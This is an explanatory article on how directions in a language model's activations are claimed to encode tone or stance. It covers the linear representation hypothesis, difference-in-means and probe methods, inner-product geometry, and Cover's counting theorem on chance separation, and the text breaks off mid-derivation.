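# Directions in a language model's activations that encode tone or stance: the evidence, its limits, and what counts as meaning

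## What does it mean to say that a direction in a model encodes tone or stance?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. As it processes a text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, search these lists for patterns that match properties people recognise. In one common experiment, they give a model a set of formal prompts and a set of casual ones, and find that the lists for the two sets differ, on average, by a consistent shift in the numbers. They then report that a "direction" in the model encodes formality. Researchers have reported similar results for sentiment, political perspective, honesty, pessimism and many other properties.

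The word "encodes" covers claims of very different strength. Sorting them out takes some geometry and a little linguistics.

### Activations as points in a space

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and the vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Layers also move information between positions, so the activation at the end of a prompt can reflect everything before it. This matters for tone because a quality like formality usually belongs to a whole sentence or letter.

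An activation made of *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* axes, the latent space of that layer. In current models *d* runs to thousands. A direction is a vector of length one in this space. To find how far an activation **a** lies along a direction **u**, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The result, **a** · **u**, is the projection. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by angle alone:

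$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at a right angle.

Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation, and someone wrote a casual and a formal version of a letter on each of three topics. The figures are invented.

| Letter about | Casual | Formal | Formal minus casual | Projections on **u** (casual, formal) |
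|---|---|---|---|---|
| a parking fine | (2, 2) | (5, 6) | (3, 4) | 2.8, 7.8 |
| a birthday | (6, 1) | (9, 5) | (3, 4) | 4.4, 9.4 |
| a refund | (1, 4) | (5, 1) | (4, −3) | 3.8, 3.8 |

For the fine and the birthday, formality moves the activation by the same vector, (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction **u** = (0.6, 0.8). Within these two topics, every text with a projection onto **u** above 6 is formal. For the refund letters, formality also changes the activation, but the shift is at a right angle to **u** (cosine similarity 0), so the two versions have the same projection.

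### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea that meaning might lie along directions became prominent with word vectors, which give each word one list of numbers regardless of context. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took such vectors from a network trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They noticed that pairs of words in the same relation differ by nearly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars". To answer questions of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", they computed *b* − *a* + *c* and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector very close to that of "queen".

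The method worked much better than chance, but much less well than the famous example suggests. On 8,000 grammatical analogies, their best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time, while guessing would be right in a small fraction of 1% of cases. Accuracy was 62% for verb forms but only 24% for adjectives. It also depended on the test. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

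The modern form of the idea comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if features, meaning properties of the input, correspond to directions in activation space. If feature 1 is present with strength *x*₁ and has direction *W*₁, feature 2 with strength *x*₂ and direction *W*₂, and so on, the activation is the sum

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

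Formality can depend on the text in a complicated way, through word choice, syntax and convention. Only its contribution to the activation has to be linear, as one term in a sum.

A space can also hold more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are present at once. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and they got a small artificial network to store five features in two dimensions. The directions can then no longer all be at right angles, so a feature that is present also produces a small projection onto the directions of others, an effect called interference. A small positive projection on a formality direction may therefore come from something unrelated to formality.

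The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" then spread quickly. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Its meaning was less clear. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features that a network uses have linear directions, from a weak version, in which some do.

The strong version has counterexamples. Engels and colleagues found that two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and other groups have reported spirals for numbers. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it claims only that some features are linear, and a defender can reply that any nonlinear feature was never one of them. Finding a sentiment direction in one model is also no evidence that a different model has a direction for formality.

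*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a strict definition of what it means for a yes-or-no concept to have a direction. Switching the concept on, with all else held fixed, must always move the representation by some positive amount along the same direction. The letters about the fine and the birthday meet this condition, but the refund letters do not.

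Real networks seldom meet it perfectly, so Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn the condition into a score. They measure the concept's shift in two contexts and take the cosine similarity, α, of the two shifts. The score has a practical meaning. Suppose that a researcher finds a formality direction from letters about fines and then uses it to sort letters about birthdays, with the threshold re-centred for the new topic. If the projections are roughly bell-shaped, the share of mistakes is about

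$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where *s* is the distance between the average formal and the average casual birthday letter, σ is the spread of the projections within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *s* four times σ, perfect alignment gives about 2% mistakes, α = 0.5 gives 16%, and α = 0 gives 50%, which is coin-tossing. A direction can thus be real and useful while still fitting new contexts badly.

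### Tone needs no target, and stance does

Tone is the manner or feeling with which something is said, as distinct from what is said. The same request to shut a window can be formal or casual, warm or hostile.

For stance, linguists have a more developed theory. John Du Bois described stance in 2007 as a triangle with a speaker, another person and an object at its corners. *Management of divergent stances as a resource to maintain progressivity* (Logren, Ilomäki and Ruusuvuori, 2025) explains that in this triangle the speaker evaluates the object and so takes a position on it, and the other person's response then aligns with that position or departs from it. If Ana tells Ben that the new bus lanes are a waste of money, she evaluates the lanes and takes a position against them. Ben's answer settles whether they agree. *Taking a stance on emotion* (Du Bois and Kärkkäinen, 2012) treats alignment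 as a matter of degree, so it is at least sensible to look for a sliding scale.

Computer scientists usually study only the side of the triangle that joins speaker and object. They ask whether a text favours the target, opposes it, or does neither. Takanashi, in *Stance*, cites the observation that a neutral stance is itself a stance, so neutral prompts differ from prompts that never mention the target.

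Usage of "stance" varies a good deal beyond that. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 28 uses of the word from 19 studies. Some scholars mean how certain speakers are of their own assertions (epistemic stance). Others include how polite, warm, distant or cold speakers are towards the other person, which is the same thing as tone. A paper on a "stance direction" may therefore be about any of these, and its prompts are a better guide to which one than its title. Here stance means a position for or against something.

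In that sense, stance always has a target, as Bhattacharya and colleagues insist, while sentiment may or may not have one. The sentence "Move the motorway money to the buses" is against the motorway and for the buses, so it has no stance label until somebody names the target. It can be labelled blunt and fairly informal without one. (Hostility is a borderline case, since people are usually hostile to somebody, but a reader can recognise a hostile sentence without knowing to whom.) A tone label is therefore a function of the text, *y*(*x*), and a stance label is a function of a text and a target, *y*(*x*, *t*). A direction for "being in favour", with no target given, would have to encode something common to support for abortion rights, a motorway and a presidential candidate. Such a direction may exist, but studying only one target cannot show that it does.

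A message's feeling can also differ from its stance. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race", which is unhappy but favourable to Hillary Clinton. Another of their examples, from a writer who is happy that Trump won, is cheerful but, on any ordinary reading, unfavourable to her. (The paper lists it as favourable, which looks like a slip.) Using cheerfulness to judge stance towards Clinton would get both messages wrong.

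In the same paper, Bhattacharya and colleagues distinguish the public stance of a message from its author's private evaluation. This distinction also applies to models. When researchers label prompts "for" and "against", the labels describe the messages, so a direction that separates the prompts reflects what the model represents about the text it was given. It does not by itself show whether the model would favor one side when asked for an opinion.

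### A claim that could turn out false

Lee and colleagues conclude that the question "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. They propose that every claim should name four things: the model *M*, the location *l* in it (usually a layer), the feature *f*, and the set or distribution *D* of test inputs.

How researchers define a feature can by itself determine the result. Nanda and colleagues tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations, could identify the colour of each stone from the activations of a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. The probe was only 62–75% accurate with the labels "black" and "white", but 99% accurate for the same network and games with "mine" and "yours", meaning the player to move and the opponent. Similarly, researchers may label text as "formal" when the model's activations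 are organised around something related, such as deference or the difference between written and spoken language.

Lee and colleagues also separate two kinds of claim that the literature tends to conflate. A claim about formation concerns the path from the text to the activation, and whether the property can be read linearly from the activation. A claim about use is about whether the model then uses the encoded property to produce its output.

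For formation, let *y*(*x*) be the correct label of input *x* and emb(*x*) its activation at the chosen location. Let ℓ be a penalty for wrong answers and ε the largest average penalty that the researchers will tolerate. The feature has a linear representation there if

$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x)+b,\;y(x)\big)\,\big]\le \varepsilon$$

This means that some fixed weights *W* and constant *b* predict the labels from the activations with a low enough average penalty over the inputs *D*. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average penalty is one minus the accuracy.

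The invented letters show that whether the claim holds depends on *D* and ε. Over letters about fines and birthdays, the direction **u** with a threshold of 6 makes no mistakes, so the claim holds for any ε. When the refund letters are included and all six letters are equally likely, no straight line in the plane sorts them all correctly. The best possible result is five out of six, an average penalty of about 0.17, so the claim fails at ε = 0.1 and holds at ε = 0.2. A paper therefore needs to state its tolerance and its inputs for its claim to have a definite meaning.

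The definition allows *W* to have several rows, in which case the reading depends on several directions together. Saying that one direction encodes formality means that a single row is enough. The average also covers the whole distribution, not just the prompts in hand. This matters because in a space of thousands of dimensions, it is easy to separate a few hundred prompts perfectly.

For use, the researchers start from a feature that passes the formation test and specify an intervention *I*, a rule for altering the activation. The model uses the representation if replacing emb(*x*) with *I*(emb(*x*)) produces the corresponding change in its output:

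$$\mathrm{emb}(x)\;\longrightarrow\; I(\mathrm{emb}(x)) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{the output changes as if the feature had changed}$$

For formality, the intervention might push the activation of a casual prompt along **u**. The model should then continue as it would have after a formal prompt. The formula doesn't specify how far to push or how closely the new output must match, so experimenters have to choose both.

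Passing the formation test does not show that the model uses the direction. A network's activations can contain information that no later layer uses, and a probe will still detect it.

### The theory covers the last layer, and most of the evidence comes from the middle

There is a mathematical case for expecting linear directions, and papers often cite it in support of linear methods in general. It applies to one place in the model. At the last layer, the model scores each possible next token *y* by taking the dot product of the activation with a vector for that token, unemb(*y*), and then converts the scores into probabilities. For two candidate tokens this gives

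$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \mathrm{emb}(x)\cdot\big(\mathrm{unemb}(\text{queen})-\mathrm{unemb}(\text{king})\big)$$

Apart from a constant for length, the right-hand side is the activation's projection onto the "queen minus king" direction. The value read from the activation is therefore also the value the model uses to set the odds, so pushing the activation along that direction must shift them.

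Jiang and colleagues go further and explain why training should align such directions. In their model, each text and the token that follows it reflect a set of hidden on-or-off concepts. When the context settles one concept, training includes a small classification task for each pair of tokens that differ in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The contexts are the same for every pair. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, so the difference vectors for all the pairs turn towards a common direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between these vectors approaches 1 in a simplified version of the training problem.

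The proof assumes that the value of every concept can be determined from the next token. This is reasonable for gender in "king" and "queen", but less so for tone. Although "purchase" and "buy" differ in formality, most of a formal letter consists of words like "the" and "of", which also appear in casual letters.

The guarantee does not hold at a middle layer, because further layers of non-linear computation stand between the activation and the output. Yet Lee and colleagues find that experiments mostly report the clearest results there. Sentiment and political perspective are easiest to read and to manipulate in the middle layers. Agarwal and colleagues, who studied pessimism, persuasion, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and truthfulness, found that both reading and steering (adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs) worked best at layer 15 of 28. The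 non-linear counterexamples have come most often from the last layer. The survey lists this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem. A researcher who finds a formality direction at layer 15 has to support it with experiments at that layer, because the theorems do not apply there.

### Three readings of "this direction encodes formality"

On the weakest reading, saying that a direction encodes tone means only that, at this layer of this model, the formal prompts in one set have higher projections onto it than the casual ones, by more than chance would produce. That is a formation claim over a narrow *D*. It can be true even if the formal prompts also happen to be longer or contain more legal vocabulary, and the direction is tracking one of those differences instead of formality.

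On a stronger reading, the projection measures formality itself. It would have to separate formal from casual prompts on topics the researchers had not used, even when the prompts match in length, subject and politeness. The shift from casual to formal would also have to point in much the same direction across topics. This is still a claim about formation, though over a far broader *D*, and it does not establish whether any later layer uses the information.

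On the strongest reading, the model also uses the direction. Moving an activation along it would make the reply more formal without changing its content, and removing the component along it would make the model worse at matching the prompt's register. Lee and colleagues define use only for a feature that has already passed the formation test, so a study that steers a model into more formal prose without checking what the direction measures in ordinary text provides half of the evidence this reading requires.

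## How is a direction computed from groups of prompts?

A researcher might start with 200 formal prompts and 200 casual ones. For a 20-token prompt, a 32-layer model produces 640 activation vectors, one for each token at each layer. The researcher first has to reduce these to one vector per prompt, then compute a single direction from the two groups of vectors. There are several reasonable ways to do each step, and they can produce quite different directions from the same prompts.

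### One vector per prompt

Some researchers fix the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models and chose a layer at about 44% of each model's depth. When they later tried ten depths, the chosen layer's AUC, averaged over concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

For steering, the layer seems to matter more. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the layers where steering works well differ greatly between concepts, and proposes a way to look for them before steering anything. For each pair of contrasting prompts, one subtracts one activation from the other, and then takes the average cosine similarity between all the resulting differences. Where this average is high, the concept moves the activations in much the same direction whatever the question.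 (A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one also needs fresh prompts to confirm it, since the best of 32 attempts owes something to luck.)

Researchers must also choose which token's activation to use. Many studies use the last token, because its activation can reflect the whole prompt. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with true and false statements that all ended in a full stop, so the last token was always the same. If casual prompts ended in exclamation marks and formal ones in full stops, the punctuation alone would make their last-token activations differ.

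The main alternative is to average over all *T* tokens of the prompt, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does:

$$\bar{\mathbf{a}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{a}_t$$

Averaging the activations over all of a prompt's tokens depends less on how the prompt ends than using only the last token's activation. But the average gives early tokens as much weight as later ones, even though their activations can reflect only the first few words. Sadeghi and Becker compared the last token with another pooling method, the maximum over tokens, and found that the last token separated the groups better for both concepts in all three models.

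Another option is to average the activations over the tokens of the model's reply. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses this method for steering because it gave better results. However, the resulting direction describes how the model writes after a formal prompt rather than how it represents the prompt.

### From two groups to a direction

The simplest method is the difference in means. With *n*₁ formal prompts and *n*₀ casual ones,

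$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{formal}}\mathbf{a}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{casual}}\mathbf{a}_j, \qquad \mathbf{u}=\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

For the invented letters about a fine, a birthday and a refund, the shifts from casual to formal were (3, 4), (3, 4) and (4, −3). The difference in means is about (3.3, 1.7), which matches none of them. Its cosine similarity is 0.89 with the shifts for the fine and the birthday, and 0.45 with the shift for the refund. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better the more closely the individual shifts align with their average.

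The subtraction is essential because the average activation over almost any set of texts consists largely of an offset from zero that all texts share. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and looked up the vocabulary items that best matched each average. All three genres gave the same list: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense", "fateful". Once they had subtracted the average over general training text, the list for fantasy began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". Subtracting one prompt group's mean from the other's removes the offset in the same way.

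A logistic probe instead learns to predict the label:

$$P(\text{formal}\mid\mathbf{a})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+b)}}$$

Training looks for the weights **w** and constant *b* that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty that keeps **w** short. The direction is **w** divided by its length. If both groups are bell-shaped with the same spread, and prompts are plentiful, a formula gives the direction in which **w** points:

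$$\mathbf{w}\;\propto\;\Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0)$$

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary along each axis inside a group and how their values on different axes vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the weight on noisy axes. The result is Fisher's linear discriminant, and in this bell-shaped case no other score has a higher AUC.

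With thousands of dimensions and only hundreds of prompts, Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker get round this by adding a constant λ to its diagonal:

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda\;\propto\;(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0)$$

When λ is very large, the noise correction disappears and **w** becomes the difference in means. As λ shrinks, the correction grows and **w** moves toward the classifier's direction.

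Principal components offer another route when the prompts come in pairs, such as a formal and a casual version of the same letter. Let **d**ᵢ be the formal activation minus the casual one for pair *i*. The leading component is the unit vector along which these differences are largest, on a squared average:

$$\mathbf{u}=\arg\max_{\|\mathbf{u}\|=1}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)^2$$

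The vectors **u** and −**u** score equally well, so the researcher has to decide which end is formal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which applies the method to a model before and after further training, handles this by making all the projections non-negative. Standard software subtracts the average difference before computing the components, which leaves only the variation in the shift from pair to pair. The leading component may then have little to do with the shift itself.

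### Same data, different directions

An invented example shows how much the directions from these methods can differ. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and casual prompts average (0, 0) while formal prompts average (1, 1). Within each group, the two numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, with variance 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

Along any direction **w**, the average projections of the two groups lie *w*₁ + *w*₂ apart, and the projections within a group have variance 4*w*₁² + 0.25*w*₂². Let *d*′ be the gap divided by the standard deviation. The AUC is then

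$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

with Φ the cumulative normal distribution, as before. The √2 is there because the AUC compares two random prompts, and the difference between their projections has twice the variance of one projection.

For the difference in means, **w** = (1, 1). The gap is 2 and the variance is 4.25, so *d*′ is 0.97 and the AUC is 0.75. The optimal classifier divides each part of the mean difference by the variance on its axis, which gives **w** = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4). The gap and the variance are then both 4.25, so *d*′ is 2.06 and the AUC is 0.93.

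| Method | Direction | Angle from the first axis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading component of paired differences | (0.99, 0.13) | 7° | 0.66 |
| Difference in means | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° | 0.75 |
| Regularised classifier, λ = 2.125 | (0.36, 0.93) | 69° | 0.86 |
| Optimal linear classifier | (0.06, 1.00) | 86° | 0.93 |

The difference in means and the optimal classifier point 41 degrees apart because the noise is uneven, even though the example has no confound or sampling error. The result for the principal component assumes that the two members of a pair have independent noise. Two letters on the same topic might share much of their noise. If they shared all of it, subtraction would cancel it, every paired difference would be exactly (1, 1), and the principal component would point in the same direction as the difference in means.

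Marks and Tegmark explain why the classifier's direction differs from the direction in which formality moves the activation. Suppose formality moves the activation along (1, 1), and an unrelated feature, such as topic, moves it back and forth along the first axis. The two directions are not at right angles, so topic also changes the projection onto (1, 1). The classifier therefore relies on the second axis, even though formality shifts both coordinates equally. The difference in means recovers (1, 1), but only if topic is unrelated to the label. If the formal prompts were mostly about law, the difference in means would include a component for law.

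In their experiments on true and false statements, probes using the plain difference in means generalised slightly better on average to new datasets than logistic regression did. This makes sense if the noise changes between datasets, because a correction fitted to the noise in one set of prompts can be wrong for another.

The correction helps a great deal on new prompts of the same kind. Sadeghi and Becker tested six combinations of model and concept. On held-out data, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.89. The best classifier used a λ close to the average within-group variance, which is where the table's value of 2.125 comes from. In the worst case, a researcher who tried only the difference in means could have concluded that the concept was barely present.

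### A displacement and a read-out

A difference in means is the displacement from the average casual activation to the average formal one. A probe instead takes in an activation and returns a number. Both are stored as lists of *d* numbers, so researchers often treat them as the same kind of thing. They compare the two by cosine similarity, or add a probe's weights to the activations as if the weights were a displacement.

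Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, bring out the distinction by changing the coordinates. Suppose someone replaces every activation **a** by *A***a**, where *A* is an invertible matrix, so that no information is lost. The displacement **v** becomes *A***v**. The read-out has to change the opposite way if it is to go on returning the same numbers:

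$$\mathbf{v}\;\mapsto\;A\mathbf{v},\qquad \mathbf{w}\;\mapsto\;(A^{-1})^{\top}\mathbf{w}$$

In the two-dimensional example, let *A* halve the first number and double the second. The displacement (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). The read-out (0.25, 4) has to double its first weight and halve its second, so it also becomes (0.5, 2), and the cosine similarity between the two rises from 0.75 to 1. This change of units also gives the noise a variance of 1 on both axes, so projecting onto the difference in means gives an AUC of 0.93 instead of 0.75.

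So one can compute a difference in means without any assumption about geometry, but projecting activations onto it brings one in. Yao and colleagues sort common quantities by the changes of coordinates that leave them intact:

| Change of coordinates | Statements that remain true |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift of the origin | Two displacements are parallel. A set of displacements spans a given number of dimensions. Some linear read-out with a constant separates the groups. |
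| Rotation with uniform rescaling | All of these, and also: two directions have a given cosine similarity or stand at right angles. A direction is the leading principal component. |
| Rotation without rescaling | All of these, and also: a vector has a given length. A steering step has a given size. |

Cosine similarity therefore depends on the assumption that a unit counts equally along every axis. Principal component analysis depends on it too, because it ranks directions by variance, and so does a logistic probe with a penalty on the length of its weight vector.

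Training produces one particular set of coordinates, and angles measured in them are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but hold that anyone making a more general claim must show that the angles stay stable across training runs. It also matters where in the model the angles are measured. Inside an attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, one can stretch some internal vectors and compress others to compensate without changing any output, so cosines between those vectors are uninformative about what the model computes. The residual stream does not allow this rescaling. A cosine of 0.3 between a warmth direction and a formality direction there is a legitimate measurement of one trained model, but weak evidence about any other.

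### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule that combines two vectors into a number, and it determines lengths and angles. The dot product is one example. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose choosing an inner product based on meaning rather than using the dot product by default.

At the last layer, the score of a next token *y* after a prompt *x* is emb(*x*) · unemb(*y*). Multiplying every unemb(*y*) by an invertible matrix *A* and every emb(*x*) by the inverse transpose of *A* leaves the scores unchanged. Training depends on these vectors only through the scores, so it provides no basis for preferring the angles in one set of coordinates over those in another.

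Their criterion relies on concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. An inner product is causal if the directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular under it.

Under this rule, three ideas of a linear concept come together. One is that word pairs in the same relation differ by parallel vectors. Another is that a linear read-out measures the concept. The last is that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves separable concepts alone. In ordinary coordinates the vector that measures and the vector that intervenes generally differ, as one would expect of a read-out and a displacement. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product, when one exists and there are enough separable concepts, turns one into the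 other:

$$\langle \mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}\rangle_C=\mathbf{u}^{\top}M\,\mathbf{v},\qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{intervene}}=M\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{measure}}$$

Park and colleagues use the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary as *M*. This evens out the variance of the word vectors, as halving one axis and doubling the other did in the small example. The choice assumes that, for a word picked at random, the value of one concept gives no information about the value of a concept separable from it. Even with this assumption, *d* numbers remain free, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for setting them.

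They tested the idea on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, mostly word forms, translations and simple meanings. For 26 of the concepts, word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than random pairs did, even when the direction was computed without the pair being tested. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. When they added the intervention vector for gender to the activation after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

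Park and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis, like the proof by Jiang and colleagues, covers only the last layer. It also requires pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. Some such pairs exist for formality, but none exist for being for or against a motorway.

The sharpest criticism of the right-angle result is that almost any two vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, as Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. In a space of *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is about 0.016 when *d* is 4,096. Evening out the variance pushes the word vectors even further apart.

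They took the code from a later paper by Park's group, which applies the same inner product to categories such as animals and mammals, and ran it on cases that should have given different results. Words for joy came out nearly at right angles to sadness, although opposites ought to have a negative cosine. Made-up categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", also came out nearly at right angles. An untrained, random vocabulary matrix gave the same results.

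This doesn't undermine the proof or the experiment with "queen", but it does mean that right angles between concepts are poor evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) adds further evidence against relying on the causal inner product. It used the inner product to map concept directions from one language to another, in 68 combinations of model and language pair. The inner product beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of them. A fake version, with the same variances assigned to random directions, beat it in 51.0%. Someone comparing tone directions at a middle layer cannot use the causal inner product to justify the cosines, and has to defend the ordinary dot product or another rule separately.

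### Concepts often lie in quiet directions

While running that test, Acharya and colleagues noticed that concept vectors lie disproportionately in directions with low variance. In 17 models, they computed differences in means at the final layer for the same 27 concepts, using words presented in isolation. They ranked the directions of the space from highest variance to lowest, then went down the ranking until they had covered half of a concept vector's squared length. On average, the directions up to that point held 93% of the total variance, compared with 76% for random vectors.

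Part of this could be an artefact, because subtracting two similar words cancels whatever they share. Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis with logistic probes and with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many candidate features without using labels. The pattern persisted in the models they checked, but it is not universal. In two small Llama 3.2 models, the concept vectors were no quieter than random ones, and in OLMoE, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, they were less quiet.

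Acharya and colleagues measured the variance of the unembedding vectors, which correspond to the model's output vocabulary. They did not test the variance of the activations, so their result does not show that differences in means lie where activations vary little. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) measures activation variance, but for steering vectors found by training instead of by subtracting means. Those vectors had only 1–2% of their squared length in the top tenth of the principal directions, where a random vector would have about 10%.

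In Sadeghi and Becker's results, correcting for noise raised the AUC for differences in means at middle layers from 0.60–0.89 to 0.96–0.98. The correction would hardly have helped if those vectors had lain wholly in directions with little noise, so at least some of each vector probably lay in noisy directions.

Under either kind of variance, a method that keeps only the top few principal components of the activations keeps the directions in which prompts vary most, whether or not that variation has anything to do with the concept. In the two-dimensional example, the top component lies within 4 degrees of the noisy axis and gives an AUC of 0.65, although a much better direction is available. So if formal and casual prompts overlap in a plot of the top two components, that is not evidence that the model lacks a formality direction.

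Such plots can still reveal a concept when it is the main thing that varies. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated clearly in the top components of their curated datasets, where the statements were simple and similar in form. In some of their less uniform datasets, the top components tended to capture other differences, such as sentence structure. Everyday formal and casual prompts are more like the less uniform datasets because they differ in topic, length and syntax. Taking components of the differences between paired prompts helps more when the pairs are closely matched. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* instead uses the labels to choose the components. It starts with a difference in means and removes the parts that lie along directions where the other classes vary more than the target class.

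## Could the groups separate by chance?

Suppose a researcher records one activation for each of ten formal and ten casual prompts, in a model with 768 numbers per activation. A linear probe trained on all twenty sorts them perfectly. This is no evidence that the activations encode formality, because the probe would have done just as well if the researcher had labelled the prompts by tossing a coin.

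### A linear probe can learn any labelling of twenty prompts

The reason is a counting theorem named after the information theorist Thomas Cover. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways of dividing *N* points into two groups that a linear classifier can reproduce without a mistake. Let *m* be the number of values the classifier can adjust, which is one weight per dimension plus the threshold. If the points are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments such as three points of a plane on one line, the count is

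$$C(N,m)=2\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings. A line has three adjustable values, so it can reproduce *C*(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings group each corner with the one diagonally opposite.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If some separating boundary passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so one old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable value, so there are *C*(*N*, *m* − 1) labellings of the first kind. Hence

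$$C(N+1,m)=C(N,m)+C(N,m-1)$$

and repeating this step leads to the sum.

When *N* is no larger than *m*, the sum includes every term and equals 2ᴺ, the total number of labellings. Twenty prompts in 768 dimensions are well below this limit, so a linear probe can reproduce all 1,048,576 of their possible labellings. Even with 1,538 prompts, two for each adjustable value, it could reproduce half of all possible labellings of those prompts.

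If there are fewer points than adjustable values, some error-free boundaries put a new point in one group and some put it in the other, so the twenty prompts do not determine how to classify a twenty-first. Cover also found in his 1965 paper that, with random labels, this ambiguity remains likely until there are more than two training points per adjustable value. Far fewer examples can be enough if formal prompts really do cluster together.

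Real activations do not fill their space evenly. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, show that the number of labellings a linear classifier can reproduce depends on how many dimensions the points span, not how many are available. If only five of its adjustable values make a difference, the classifier could reproduce 10,072 labellings of twenty prompts, about 1% of the total. But the theorem is about exact separation, so if the activations lie close to a low-dimensional subspace but not exactly in it, the slight departures are enough to make every labelling possible again.

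### Two random groups look far apart

Nobody fits a difference in means to separate the groups, so it might seem safer than a probe. It has the same problem. Suppose the activations are pure noise, with each of the *d* numbers varying independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher divides the prompts at random into two groups of *n*. Each coordinate of a group's mean has variance 1/*n*, so each coordinate of the difference has variance 2/*n*. Adding up *d* coordinates gives the difference a squared length of about 2*d*/*n*. The gap between the two means, measured along their own difference, is simply the length of that difference:

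$$\text{gap}=\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0\|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}$$

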